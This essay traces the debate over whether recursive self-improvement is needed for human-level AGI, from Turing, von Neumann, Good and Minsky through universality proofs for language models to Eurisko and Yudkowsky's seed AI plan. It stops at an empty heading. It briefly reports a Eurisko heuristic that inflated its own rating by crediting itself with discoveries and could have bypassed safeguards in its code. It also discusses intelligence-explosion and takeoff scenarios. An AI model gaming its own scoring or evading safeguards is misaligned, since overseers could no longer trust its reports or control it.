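# Is recursive self-improvement necessary for human-level artificial general intelligence?

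## What the question asks

Human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match people across most or all cognitive tasks, from reading a contract to planning a journey. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves its own design, or builds a better system, and each gain makes the next one easier to find. Writers on AI have linked the two ideas for decades, and some have claimed that a machine will reach human level only if it can enlarge or redesign itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, coined the term "seed AI" for a program that would start below human level and reach it by improving its own design.

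The reply is short. People are generally intelligent, and no person enlarges or redesigns their own brain, so why should a machine have to?

The answer matters largely because of what would come afterwards. "Takeoff" is the usual word for the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and for the speed of that passage. If self-improvement is the only road to human level, then any machine that arrives there is already good at improving itself, and may well keep going. If people can build such a machine by ordinary engineering, the arrival and the takeoff could be separate events. (Whether a machine needs self-redesign to go far *beyond* people is another question again, and arguments about that one often leak into this one.)

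### Four kinds of improvement

Much of the disagreement arises because "self-improvement" can mean at least four things. The example of a language program that cannot use French can show how they differ.

Most such programs today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. The program makes a guess, such as the next word of a text, and a rule adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. This repeats an enormous number of times.

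Suppose engineers now train the program on a few thousand French books. The weights change, and afterwards the program can translate Molière. The number of weights, their arrangement and the rule that adjusts them stay the same. This is *learning within a fixed design*, and it most closely resembles what a person does in a French class. In a harder version, continual learning, the program would learn French from conversations with users after its release, and retain it without losing its Spanish.

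The next change is *capacity growth*, in which the program gets more memory or, say, twice as many weights. It then has room for regional slang and medieval spelling, but it learns each new word exactly as before. An engineer may install the memory, or the program may order it for itself, and only in the second case has the program enlarged itself.

*Self-redesign* is a deeper change because it alters how the program learns. The program analyses its own learning rule and writes a more efficient one, so that it learns Portuguese from a tenth of the text it needed for French.

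Finally, in *successor-building*, the program creates a new network instead of changing itself. It writes the code for the new network, selects the books to train it on, runs the training and checks the results. The new network handles French better than the old program, which can still be used to translate menus.

The boundaries are sometimes unclear because data can act as code. For example, a program that stores notes on how to study and then follows them has changed how it learns without changing its learning rule. The clear cases still differ enough that we can infer very little about the others from a claim about one.

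### What makes improvement recursive

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, separated three levels of software self-change, a distinction that cuts across these four. Self-modification changes a program's code without making it more capable, as when a computer virus scrambles its own code to evade a scanner. Self-improvement, the weak form, tunes a program to its task or surroundings. His example is genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate settings against a known measure of success. The gains come quickly and then dwindle, and the underlying algorithm seldom turns into a fundamentally more capable one. Recursive self-improvement, the strong form, requires a system to improve its own ability to improve, and such a system might replace its whole algorithm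 several times.

Improvement can repeat without being recursive in this sense. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is run on its own code. In his illustrative figures, it gains 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. He also excludes adding hardware, because a system that buys more memory of a type it already has becomes more powerful but no better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory.

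Much of what is called self-improvement is not fully recursive, because the part of the system that makes the improvements stays as its designers built it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a program that rewrites its own code, tests each new version on programming problems and archives the successful ones as starting points for further versions. The loop still included a hand-written step that the program could not change. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the design so that the system can also modify the mechanism that makes the improvements.

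By Yampolskiy's strict standard, a truly recursive system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns altogether. In 2015 he knew of no working example. The dispute over AGI doesn't need so strict a standard. A system whose gains help it find further gains, but which stalls at about the human level, would fail his test. It would still have reached human level by the route that some writers think is the only one.

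It also matters who the "self" is. Yampolskiy called improvement direct when the system makes all the changes itself, and indirect when, for example, AI programs and human scientists make them together. He thought a limited form of indirect improvement was already under way, with computer scientists using steadily better software to build better AI, but he would not call it self-improvement as long as the scientists themselves stayed the same. Similarly, *recursive self improvement*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes human history as self-improvement of a sort, because each generation inherits knowledge and tools from the last, but does not count it as recursive because human brains stay the same.

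Writers in 2026 still use the term in both a narrow and a wide sense. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, uses a narrow sense, in which a system inspects and deliberately modifies its own optimisation mechanisms. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the wide one. They argue that recursive improvement can take place across a research system of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, not only within one program that rewrites itself, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. They also warn that evidence that AI helps with AI research is not evidence that better AI helps more, or that the process can sustain itself.

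The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes "easy RSI" from "hard RSI". Easy RSI is GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch. Hard RSI is GPT-5 turning itself into something with a different architecture without losing anything it had stored, which the poster suspects may be impossible for neural networks. One commenter objects that RSI is a continuum and asks how little humans must be involved before it counts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described a point on that continuum in October 2025 when he wrote, as Scientific American reported, that the company had "AI that improves bits of the next AI" but did not yet have self-improving AI.

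The wide sense is more useful for this dispute because it includes the route AI companies are taking. But in that sense, calling recursive self-improvement necessary means only that AI must help with the research, which is a much weaker claim than that AI must rewrite itself to reach human level.

### Three senses of "necessary"

Self-improvement would be necessary by definition if it were part of what "AGI" means. The way to test that claim is to check whether researchers' definitions require self-improvement, since no experiment could settle it.

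Recursive self-improvement would be necessary *in principle* if no machine of fixed design could reach human level, no matter how large it was or how long its builders trained it. A single human-level machine of fixed design would refute this claim, however expensive or slow it was. A sound argument that such a machine is possible would also refute it, which is why the human brain comes up in the debate. The failure of any particular machine is little evidence for the claim, since the next fixed design might succeed. To establish it, someone would have to show that every fixed design has a limit below human level.

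Recursive self-improvement would be necessary *in practice* if nobody will build human-level AGI without it at feasible cost and in feasible time. This could be true even if a human-level machine with a fixed design is possible. A project would clearly refute the claim if people did the research, the machine's design stayed fixed while it learned, and the machine reached human level. Until that happens, the evidence is indirect: how far training under human direction has come, what still blocks it, and how much faster the work goes when AI systems do part of it.

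That last kind of evidence can mislead. Suppose AGI arrives in a year when AI systems write most of the code at the company that builds it. That would show that AI did much of the work, but not that people couldn't have done it alone, perhaps some years later. To show that AI's help was necessary, we would have to compare what happened with what people could have managed on their own, which we can't observe.

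The practical claim is the hardest of the three to refute. A human-built AGI of fixed design would refute both it and the in-principle claim, but a proof that such a machine is possible would refute the in-principle claim and not the practical one.

### Do definitions of AGI require self-redesign?

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in nearly any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His definition doesn't specify how a system acquires these abilities. The definition in the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, comes a little closer to requiring self-improvement. It includes "a reasonable degree of self-understanding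 and autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system at its creation. Most adults would meet this definition without altering how their brains learn.

Burnell and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, propose comparing an AI system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school on each of ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. The framework covers what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so. It therefore includes learning a language but not self-redesign, which is one way a system might gain such abilities. The nearest item to self-redesign is metacognitive control, which includes choosing a learning strategy, such as dropping material one already knows. A student who puts away the easy flashcards changes her study plan without changing how her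 brain learns.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to quantify the idea. It counts a system as AGI if its abilities are at least as broad and at least as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results, and makes each worth 10 points out of 100. The paper scores two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

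| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The totals describe models as of October 2025 and depend on the equal weighting, which Hendrycks and colleagues admit is one choice among many. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which means taking in new information from recent experience and keeping it. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch a remedy in which an add-on module keeps adjusting the model's weights as experience comes in. That would be learning within a fixed design, with a little capacity growth if one counts the module, so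 even the largest gap on their list does not require a system that redesigns itself.

They also list self-improving AI separately from AGI, under the name "recursive AI". They define it as an AI that can carry out the entire cycle of AI research and development without human input and produce markedly more advanced systems. They note that any of the other kinds of AI on the list, including recursive AI, might come before or after AGI.

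If AGI had to match *every* person at their own trade, it would have to be able to build successors, because some people design AI systems for a living. Neither test requires this, since one uses secondary-school leavers as its yardstick and the other a single well-educated adult. Even on the stricter reading, building successors would be something an AGI could do once it existed, not evidence of how it was developed. Nor would it imply unlimited improvement. J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-Improving AI*, supposed that people can eventually create an artificial intellect equal to their own. That intellect could then create another of the same level, but it does not follow that either it or its makers could go on improving without limit.

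A few texts differ. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) lists, among its requirements for AI, a design that makes self-improvement feasible in realistic operation. This is the closest any of these texts comes to the definitional claim, but it isn't very close, because a system that can feasibly improve itself need not have done so to reach human level. The paper also does not rule out that a fairly compact system could reach that level. Yampolskiy raises a different objection in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020). He denies that humans are general intelligences, so on his view AGI and human-level AI are different things. Anyone who agrees with him can drop the word "general" and ask the same question about human-level AI.

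Self-improvement, then, is not necessary by definition. The claims in principle and in practice remain.

### The argument from humans

The main argument against necessity in principle runs as follows.

1. People have general intelligence at the human level.
2. No person enlarges their own brain or redesigns the way it learns. People gain knowledge and skill by learning within a design that they did not choose and cannot edit.
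3. Whatever a brain does that matters for general intelligence, a machine could do as well, under the same restriction.
4. Therefore a machine could reach human-level general intelligence without enlarging or redesigning itself.

The conclusion is about what is possible, and it includes no estimate of cost or time. It also doesn't cover AI systems building their successors. People don't rebuild their brains, but they do build AI systems, and the four steps don't establish whether people can build human-level AGI without help from the systems they have already built.

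## 1936–1966: the first proposals for machines that improve themselves

Most of the positions in this dispute were in print by 1966. They differ mainly on whether a machine would have to improve itself before it could match people, or would match people first and improve itself afterwards. A 1936 mathematical paper also largely answers the question in principle, although its author was working on a different problem.

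### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine answers typed questions and tries to pass for a person. He said he would be surprised if the machine needed more than about a billion binary digits of storage, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Based on his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, he estimated that about sixty people might write that much by hand in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

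The sum is partly a joke, but it shows that he did not think a machine had to learn in order to match an adult. He thought sixty patient people might write such a program by hand, but that learning would be quicker.

Turing's quicker way was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The builders would supply the mechanism, and education would fill the blank sheets. In the simplest version, the mechanism makes the machine less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment signal, and more likely to repeat whatever it did before a reward. Rewards and punishments carry too little information to teach the machine everything, so the teacher would also give it orders and facts in a symbolic language. Turing had built one such child machine and taught it a few things,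 but he admitted that his teaching was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Turing did not expect anyone to get the child program right at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one version, see how well it learned, change the program and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the program's structure as the hereditary material, the changes as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who could trace a weakness to its cause could probably think of a change to fix it.

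In this scheme, people improve the machine's design, and the machine learns within whatever design it has. Turing saw that even this might look paradoxical, because if a machine's rules completely determine how it will react to anything, it seems unable to learn new ones. He answered that the rules of operation never change, and that learning changes only rules "of a rather less pretentious kind", which hold for a while. He compared the arrangement to the United States Constitution. Some of the learned rules could even be about reasoning, such as a rule against using a slow method after another has proved quicker.

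Elsewhere in the paper he answered critics who had said that a machine could never be the subject of its own thought. He replied that a machine might help to write its own programs, predict the effect of changes to its own structure, and modify its programs after observing the results of its behaviour. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams", but his plan for reaching the adult level doesn't depend on them.

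### Two critical sizes

Turing also compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were below this critical size, meaning that an idea put to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a "smallish proportion" of minds were above it, where one idea may lead to a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be above it too. If he was right about people, a machine could match most adults and still be below the critical size.

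The mathematician John von Neumann proposed a different critical size, for machines that build machines, in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which were published in 1966. He imagined an automaton floating in a container of loose parts, such as artificial neurons, muscles, girders and tools that join or cut, which it could pick up and put together. He asked whether it could build something more complicated than itself.

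Von Neumann concluded that an automaton with fewer than some minimum number of parts can only build simpler ones, but that above this threshold it can build its equal or something better, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". The threshold would explain why living things reproduce and have had much more elaborate descendants over evolutionary time, even though machine tools are more complicated than the things they make. A machine that builds another must contain a full description of it as well as instructions for assembling it, so one might expect each generation to be simpler than the last. Von Neumann guessed that, with a dozen or two kinds of part, the minimum would run into the millions. But he had no good estimate, and he warned that all of this would stay vague until someone had defined "complication" correctly.

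This is successor-building, and it could be recursive, but its connection to intelligence is less clear. Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how difficult and involved an object's activities can be, which sounds close to intelligence. But his evidence came from reproduction and descent, which also occur in bacteria. A machine could pass his threshold while remaining far below human level, and it might reach human level without being able to assemble anything.

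### Minsky's order and Good's

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that ten people spend two months of the following summer studying artificial intelligence. Self-improvement is the fifth of their seven topics, and they cover it in three sentences. They thought a machine with real intelligence would probably do things that "may best be described as self-improvement". They wanted to further examine existing suggestions for achieving this, and expected that abstract theory could help too.

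The proposers inferred self-improvement from intelligence, which does not imply that a machine must improve itself to become intelligent. They also did not think that a machine had to grow. They allowed that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they mainly blamed "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

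Marvin Minsky, one of the four proposers, set out an order of events in September 1966, in a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. He argued that to improve itself substantially, a program would first need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. The programs of 1966 weren't quite smart enough and could only improve programs much simpler than themselves, which put them below something like von Neumann's threshold. Once people wrote programs that could really improve themselves, he expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to follow. As the machine and its model of itself got better, people would start to notice what they call consciousness, intuition and intelligence, and eventually there would be beings on earth intellectually superior to us.

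In Minsky's account, self-improvement comes first and intelligence follows, which makes him the clearest forerunner of the seed AI. He claimed only that self-improvement would be sufficient, not that it was necessary. His starting requirement, that a program can recognise an improvement in its *general* problem-solving, may also be higher than it looks. The program has to judge whether a change that helps with chess will do harm in law or in French, and a program that can judge that may already have much of the intelligence the process was supposed to produce.

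I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, started with a much more capable machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) makes a five-step argument.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
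3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

The third step is less secure than it sounds, because the definition guarantees only that the machine designs better than we do, which doesn't quite imply that it can design something better than itself. That is plausible, since less able designers produced it, but the difficulty of finding the next improvement might increase more than the designer's ability to find it. Later arguments about takeoff depended on this point.

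Good's loop begins with a machine that is already far more intelligent than any human. A machine that merely equals a competent engineer doesn't meet his definition, so his argument doesn't cover what such a machine could do. Good thought the designers of the first ultraintelligent machine would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and he devoted much of the paper to a theory of how the brain might physically store meanings and memories. In his account, people get a machine to human level and well past it before the explosion begins, so citing him to show that AI needs recursive self-improvement to reach human level reverses his order of events.

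### Why self-modification adds nothing that a fixed machine could not compute

None of these proposals settles whether a machine of fixed design could match a person. The relevant mathematics comes from Turing's 1936–7 paper on computable numbers, which introduced the concept of computability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*.

A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and a tape of squares that is as long as it needs. At each step it reads the symbol in one square, and the table determines what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which internal state it enters next. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other. With the other machine's table written on its tape, it can look up each step there without changing its own table. Turing concluded in 1950 that, "considerations of speed apart", people don't need to design a new machine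 for each new kind of computing, because one digital computer can do it all with suitable programs.

Now take a program that rewrites itself. Let pₜ be the text of the program at step t, dₜ its data, and xₜ whatever comes in from outside. Then

(pₜ₊₁, dₜ₊₁) = F(pₜ, dₜ, xₜ)

where F is simply the way the computer carries out instructions. The program p changes as it runs, and F does not. A universal machine can keep p on its tape as data, next to d, and apply F over and over. Given the same inputs it will produce the same outputs as the self-rewriting program, and its own rules will be the same at the end as at the start. So self-modification adds no computable function, meaning no function that a fixed machine couldn't already compute.

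Suppose two programs, A and B, form French plurals. Line 10 of A is "add -s". When a teacher corrects A, it works out a better rule and overwrites line 10. Line 10 of B is "apply the rule in the notebook". When corrected, B works out the better rule in the same way but writes it in the notebook, so the program itself never changes.

| Input | A's line 10 | B's notebook | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
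| *chat* | add -s | add -s | *chats* |
| *cheval* | add -s | add -s | *chevals* (wrong) |
| correction: *chevaux* | A overwrites it | B overwrites it | none |
| *journal* | change -al to -aux, otherwise add -s | change -al to -aux, otherwise add -s | *journaux* |

Asked next for the plural of *bal*, both will answer *baux*. It should be *bals*, and both will need another correction.

One could fairly object that if B's notebook held the rule by which B *learns*, and B kept rewriting that rule, B would be redesigning itself in every sense that matters, even though line 10 never changed. A stronger form of the argument avoids this objection. Suppose a self-redesigning system reaches human level after its thousandth rewrite. Its program at that moment is a finite piece of text. Someone could in principle have typed in that text and the accompanying data on the first day and forbidden any further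 rewriting. The machine would then have started at human level, and could have gone on learning by whatever method that program used, as people do.

So if a self-improving program can reach human level, there is also a human-level program that never redesigns itself. Self-improvement may be a way to find that program, perhaps the only practical one. If no program can match a human brain, rewriting won't produce one. Either way, self-redesign isn't what makes a human-level program possible. This reasoning assumes the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted but unproved view that a Turing machine can carry out any computation that anything can. Under that thesis, the reasoning also applies to machines that rebuild their own hardware.

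In 1950 Turing discussed proven limits that apply to every fixed machine. Gödel's theorem and related results, one of them Turing's own, show that for any given machine there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. A machine cannot escape these limits by changing itself, because a self-rewriting program, taken together with the F that runs it, is also a fixed machine. Turing pointed out that nobody had proved people free of such limits either.

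### Time, memory and a supply of paper

"Considerations of speed apart" is a large exception. To find one name in an unsorted list of a million, a program may have to check every name. If the list is in alphabetical order, it can check the middle name, discard the half that cannot contain the one it wants, and repeat, finishing in about twenty checks. A program that discovers and adopts the second method can't compute anything new, but it runs much faster. Speed matters because a machine that took a century to answer an ordinary question would not be at human level in any useful sense. Self-modification could therefore be very valuable in practice, though a programmer can also supply faster methods.

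Memory is a harder limit, because a real computer lacks the endless tape of a universal machine. Turing measured a machine's storage capacity by the number of binary digits needed to tell its possible states apart, and put the Manchester computer of 1950 at about 165,000. Such a machine cannot take in 200,000 random binary digits and repeat them back. Self-redesign would not help, because the rewritten program has to fit into the same store, but adding memory would.

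The extra memory doesn't have to be inside the machine, however. In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing observed that a person with paper, pencil and rubber who follows strict instructions is in effect a universal machine. The 1950 paper also describes a human "computer" with a book of rules and an unlimited supply of paper. Hardly anyone could multiply two fifty-digit numbers mentally, because it takes 2,500 small multiplications and a long addition. On paper, it requires the times table, the ability to carry a digit, and care in keeping one's place. The same person could multiply thousand-digit numbers with more paper and patience, without needing any more mental ability.

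If the paper counts as an enlargement of the person, then every child with an exercise book has enlarged herself, and the claim that machines must do the same becomes trivial. Notes also help only those who can find the right page and understand it, so a beginner would not become a physicist after an hour in a physics library. How much a neural network of fixed size can hold internally, and how much it can leave to notes, is an empirical question that became pressing after 2023.

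### Language models as universal computers

There are now also universality results for language models, the programs that predict text. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) starts with the memory limit. A language model works from a limited length of text, for example 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). With randomness switched off, this limit makes it equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, which cannot perform some computations.

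Schuurmans gave one such model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, an external memory of named entries. In each cycle, a short script fetches the next prompt from the memory, fills in the stored values it refers to, sends it to the model, and stores whatever the model's reply assigns to each name. The script does only simple pattern matching, so that it can't account for the result by itself. He then wrote one prompt for each state of a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. The model can therefore receive only a finite set of prompts, and one can check its reply to each. With the memory attached, the model simulated the universal machine exactly, without any change to its weights.

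Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) addressed the objection that the script and the memory aren't part of the language model. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, they did without both by using the model's own output as the memory. The model reads a few symbols at the front of a long string and writes its answer at the back. The reading window then moves along by one, so the model eventually reads what it has written. They proved that 2,027 rules, each specifying what to write for the symbols read, are enough to imitate the same tiny universal machine. They then found a single set of standing instructions under which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with fixed weights, applied every rule correctly. Earlier work, including that of Merrill and Sabharwal, had examined what such models can compute with a bounded amount of step-by-step reasoning, whereas this construction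 sets no bound.

The memory limit also matters in the proof. If the model wrote exactly one symbol each time the window moved, the string it was processing would never get longer, and the machine would have only as much memory as its input took up. The machine is universal because some rules write two symbols, which lets the string grow.

Both results assume unlimited storage, in the memory or in the output, and a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt. The second also requires the model to add symbols to the far end of a queue, although Google trained it to continue a text from where the text stops. The procedure would also be extremely slow, because each step of a toy computer takes at least one run of an enormous network.

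A model that can compute something also won't necessarily learn to compute it. In both studies people wrote the program and the model only had to follow it, much as Turing's human computer could work through a calculation in astronomy without knowing what a planet is. Universality means that for any algorithm, some text will make the model carry it out. The proofs don't show whether training on a limited supply of examples would ever enable a model to find that text itself. To get human-level intelligence from the 15-state machine, someone would first have to put a human-level program on its tape, and Turing estimated that writing one by hand would take sixty people fifty years.

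## 1976–2007: self-rewriting programs and the plan for a seed AI

In 1966 Minsky judged that existing programs could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Ten years later Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, completed AM, a program that looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. AM stalled, and Lenat came to think this was because it couldn't change its own methods. He then built Eurisko, which could. Both enthusiasts and sceptics of recursive self-improvement have used Eurisko as their main example ever since.

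### AM and the prime numbers

Lenat gave AM about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory and about 250 heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but aren't guaranteed to work. AM stored each concept as a form with spaces for a definition, examples, related concepts and a number for how interesting the concept seemed. Most spaces started out blank. AM also kept a prioritized list of possible jobs, such as finding examples of a concept. It took the job at the top and applied the relevant heuristics, which filled in a blank, defined a new concept or added jobs to the list.

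In this way AM got from sets to counting numbers, and then to multiplication and divisors. One heuristic was to look at cases where an operation gives an extreme result, so AM looked for numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor. The numbers with exactly two are the primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. The numbers with three include 4, 9, 25 and 49, and AM found that each is the square of a prime. It then conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, but it had no means of proving anything.

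After that, most of AM's new concepts were dull. Lenat had written its heuristics for sets, and they gave poor guidance in number theory. Although AM could discover the primes, it couldn't discover a heuristic for working with them.

### Eurisko: heuristics that alter heuristics

Lenat's remedy was to store heuristics in the same format as concepts, so that one heuristic could work on another. Suppose heuristic A recommends generalising any concept that has few examples, and five of its 200 uses have been very fruitful (the figures are invented). Heuristic B recommends making a narrower version of anything with mostly poor results and a few excellent ones. Applied to A, B might produce a heuristic that recommends generalising concepts with few examples only if they concern numbers. Eurisko would try the new heuristic and adjust its rating according to the results. B was stored with the other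 heuristics, so they could alter it, and it could also be applied to itself. This is self-redesign, because the heuristics determined how Eurisko found new heuristics.

Eurisko's best-known success was in a 1981 tournament of *Traveller*, a science-fiction game in which each player designs a fleet of warships within a budget. Eurisko simulated large numbers of battles, and Lenat regularly reviewed and weeded the results. The resulting fleet was mostly small, slow, heavily armoured ships, and it beat every other entry. The organisers changed the rules, but Lenat and Eurisko won again in 1982. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko about 40%, and he thought neither could have won alone.

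In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI, "or, for that matter, of any AI". He judged programs by whether they had done at least one thing that no human had, and he thought Eurisko had met this standard in fields from games to chip design.

Self-modification also caused a new kind of fault. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced soon had almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery. Another new heuristic recommended deleting all heuristics that the machine had produced, and was itself one of the first to be deleted. Because the heuristics could access all of Eurisko's code, they could have bypassed any safeguard written there, so Lenat protected a small part of the program from changes by the rest.

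### Why Eurisko stalled

Eurisko also ran out of improvements. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown traced much of AM's success to the programming language, Lisp. AM's concepts were short Lisp programs, and a small change to a mathematical program in Lisp often produces another piece of mathematics. For example, a program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their items one by one to the end. If the comparison of items is deleted, the program tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is a short step from the idea of number.

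Heuristics were longer, and a small change to one usually produced nonsense. Lenat therefore divided each heuristic into many small parts, so that changing any one part would probably produce something meaningful. But people had to devise the vocabulary for these parts and add to it for each new field.

Lenat also drew a broader conclusion, that the programs knew too little. He came to think that a program can learn only things close to what it already knows, so one that knows little has little it can learn next. He decided that programs needed ordinary knowledge before they could improve themselves, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

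Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, allowed that Lenat's results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, but thought other researchers had wrongly treated Eurisko as a failed hypothesis when they could have reused its parts. Even Cyc apparently made no use of Eurisko's self-modifying heuristics. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers had not reused Eurisko because its source code was not open and its design was too complex to rebuild in an afternoon.

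He may have been right about the neglect, and one abandoned program can't establish a limit for all the others. But Hall pointed out that genetic programming, a later technique that breeds programs by mutation and selection, met the same limit on complexity as AM and Eurisko because the search for the next improvement became too large. He also noted that critics of self-improvement cite Lenat's two programs most often, although those programs came closest to the kind of learning everyone wanted.

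### Solomonoff's order of events

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who had attended the Dartmouth summer meeting on AI in 1956, gave self-improvement a definite place in a sequence. His 1985 paper *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* took that meeting as its starting point and listed six milestones still to come:

1. a general theory of problem solving;
2. a machine that can usefully work on the problem of improving itself;
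3. a machine that can read almost any English text and absorb most of what is in it;
4. a machine with a general problem-solving ability near that of a human, in the fields for which it was designed;
5. a machine with an ability near that of the whole computer science community;
6. a machine with many times the ability of that community.

Solomonoff's sequence of milestones puts self-improvement two places before human level, the reverse of Good's order. But the self-improvement milestone requires only that the machine be useful in the work, so an assistant that speeds up its own designers would satisfy it. Solomonoff was also only forecasting the order of the milestones, which doesn't imply that the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

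### The plan for a seed AI

Yudkowsky made the fullest case for reaching human-level AI through self-improvement. He was using his new term, "seed AI", by September 1998, when *Coding a Transhuman AI* listed "The Art of Seed AIs" among its alternative titles (Yudkowsky, 1998). His project always aimed beyond human level. In the 1999 plan, the machine would pass that level by repeatedly redesigning itself, each time with the intelligence it had gained. He wanted such a machine by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology, the manufacture of things atom by atom, would otherwise arrive first and destroy humanity.

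Yudkowsky set out the theory in a long 2001 paper, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, and revised it the following year in *Levels of Organization*. In the later paper, he argued that our ancestors had elaborate brains long before they had general intelligence, which came last and had little time to reshape the older parts. People building an AI, however, can plan for generality from the start. They could put together crude versions of all the necessary parts, including senses, concepts and deliberate thought, and get what he called "a complete but imbecilic mind". This mind could then use whatever intelligence it had to help build the rest of itself.

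He argued that an AI far below human level could still help improve its own design, much as an optimising compiler helps programmers. The compiler translates their code into machine instructions and makes them more efficient. It does not understand the code, and a skilled person can still do better on a short passage. But it works very fast and does not tire, so it can put far more effort into each line than any person would, and programmers now leave nearly all such work to it. An AI might do the same for slightly harder parts of its own design, provided that its programmers gave it small components to work on and clear measures of success.

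He listed other advantages that a machine might have over people:

- A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while the chips of 2002 executed billions of steps in sequence, so simple trains of thought could run much faster than ours.
- People can't observe how they form a memory or a concept, let alone adjust it. A machine could have access to its own workings at every level.
- A machine can add hardware. By Yudkowsky's figures, the part of the brain behind the forehead gained about sixfold in capacity relative to other primates over five million years. With computing power per dollar doubling every 18 months, a computer gains as much in 3.9 years.
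- AIs could exchange memories and skills directly, without having to put them into words.

The AI's most important advantage in the plan is a sense for code. People see a face at once because a large part of the brain is devoted to vision, but they have nothing similar for programs. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter working out a picture one dot at a time. Programmers who understood how senses work could give an AI a sense for code. The AI might then program better than people while it was still far behind them at nearly everything else, and programming is the skill it needs to improve itself.

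In *Milestones for GISAI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) described how a seed AI might be built. The programmers would first write the AI's concepts by hand, starting with something like "three billiard balls". Then they would delete "three" and put the AI in a simulated world where the concept is useful, to see whether it formed the concept again by itself. Eurisko-style heuristics would improve one another in the background. He guessed that an AI early in this process could learn noughts and crosses. Later it would begin to use its general intelligence to modify itself, and would rewrite itself in machine code. In the last stage its skills would rise to human level, and the programmers' work would look more like teaching than programming.

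### Did Yudkowsky think self-improvement was necessary?

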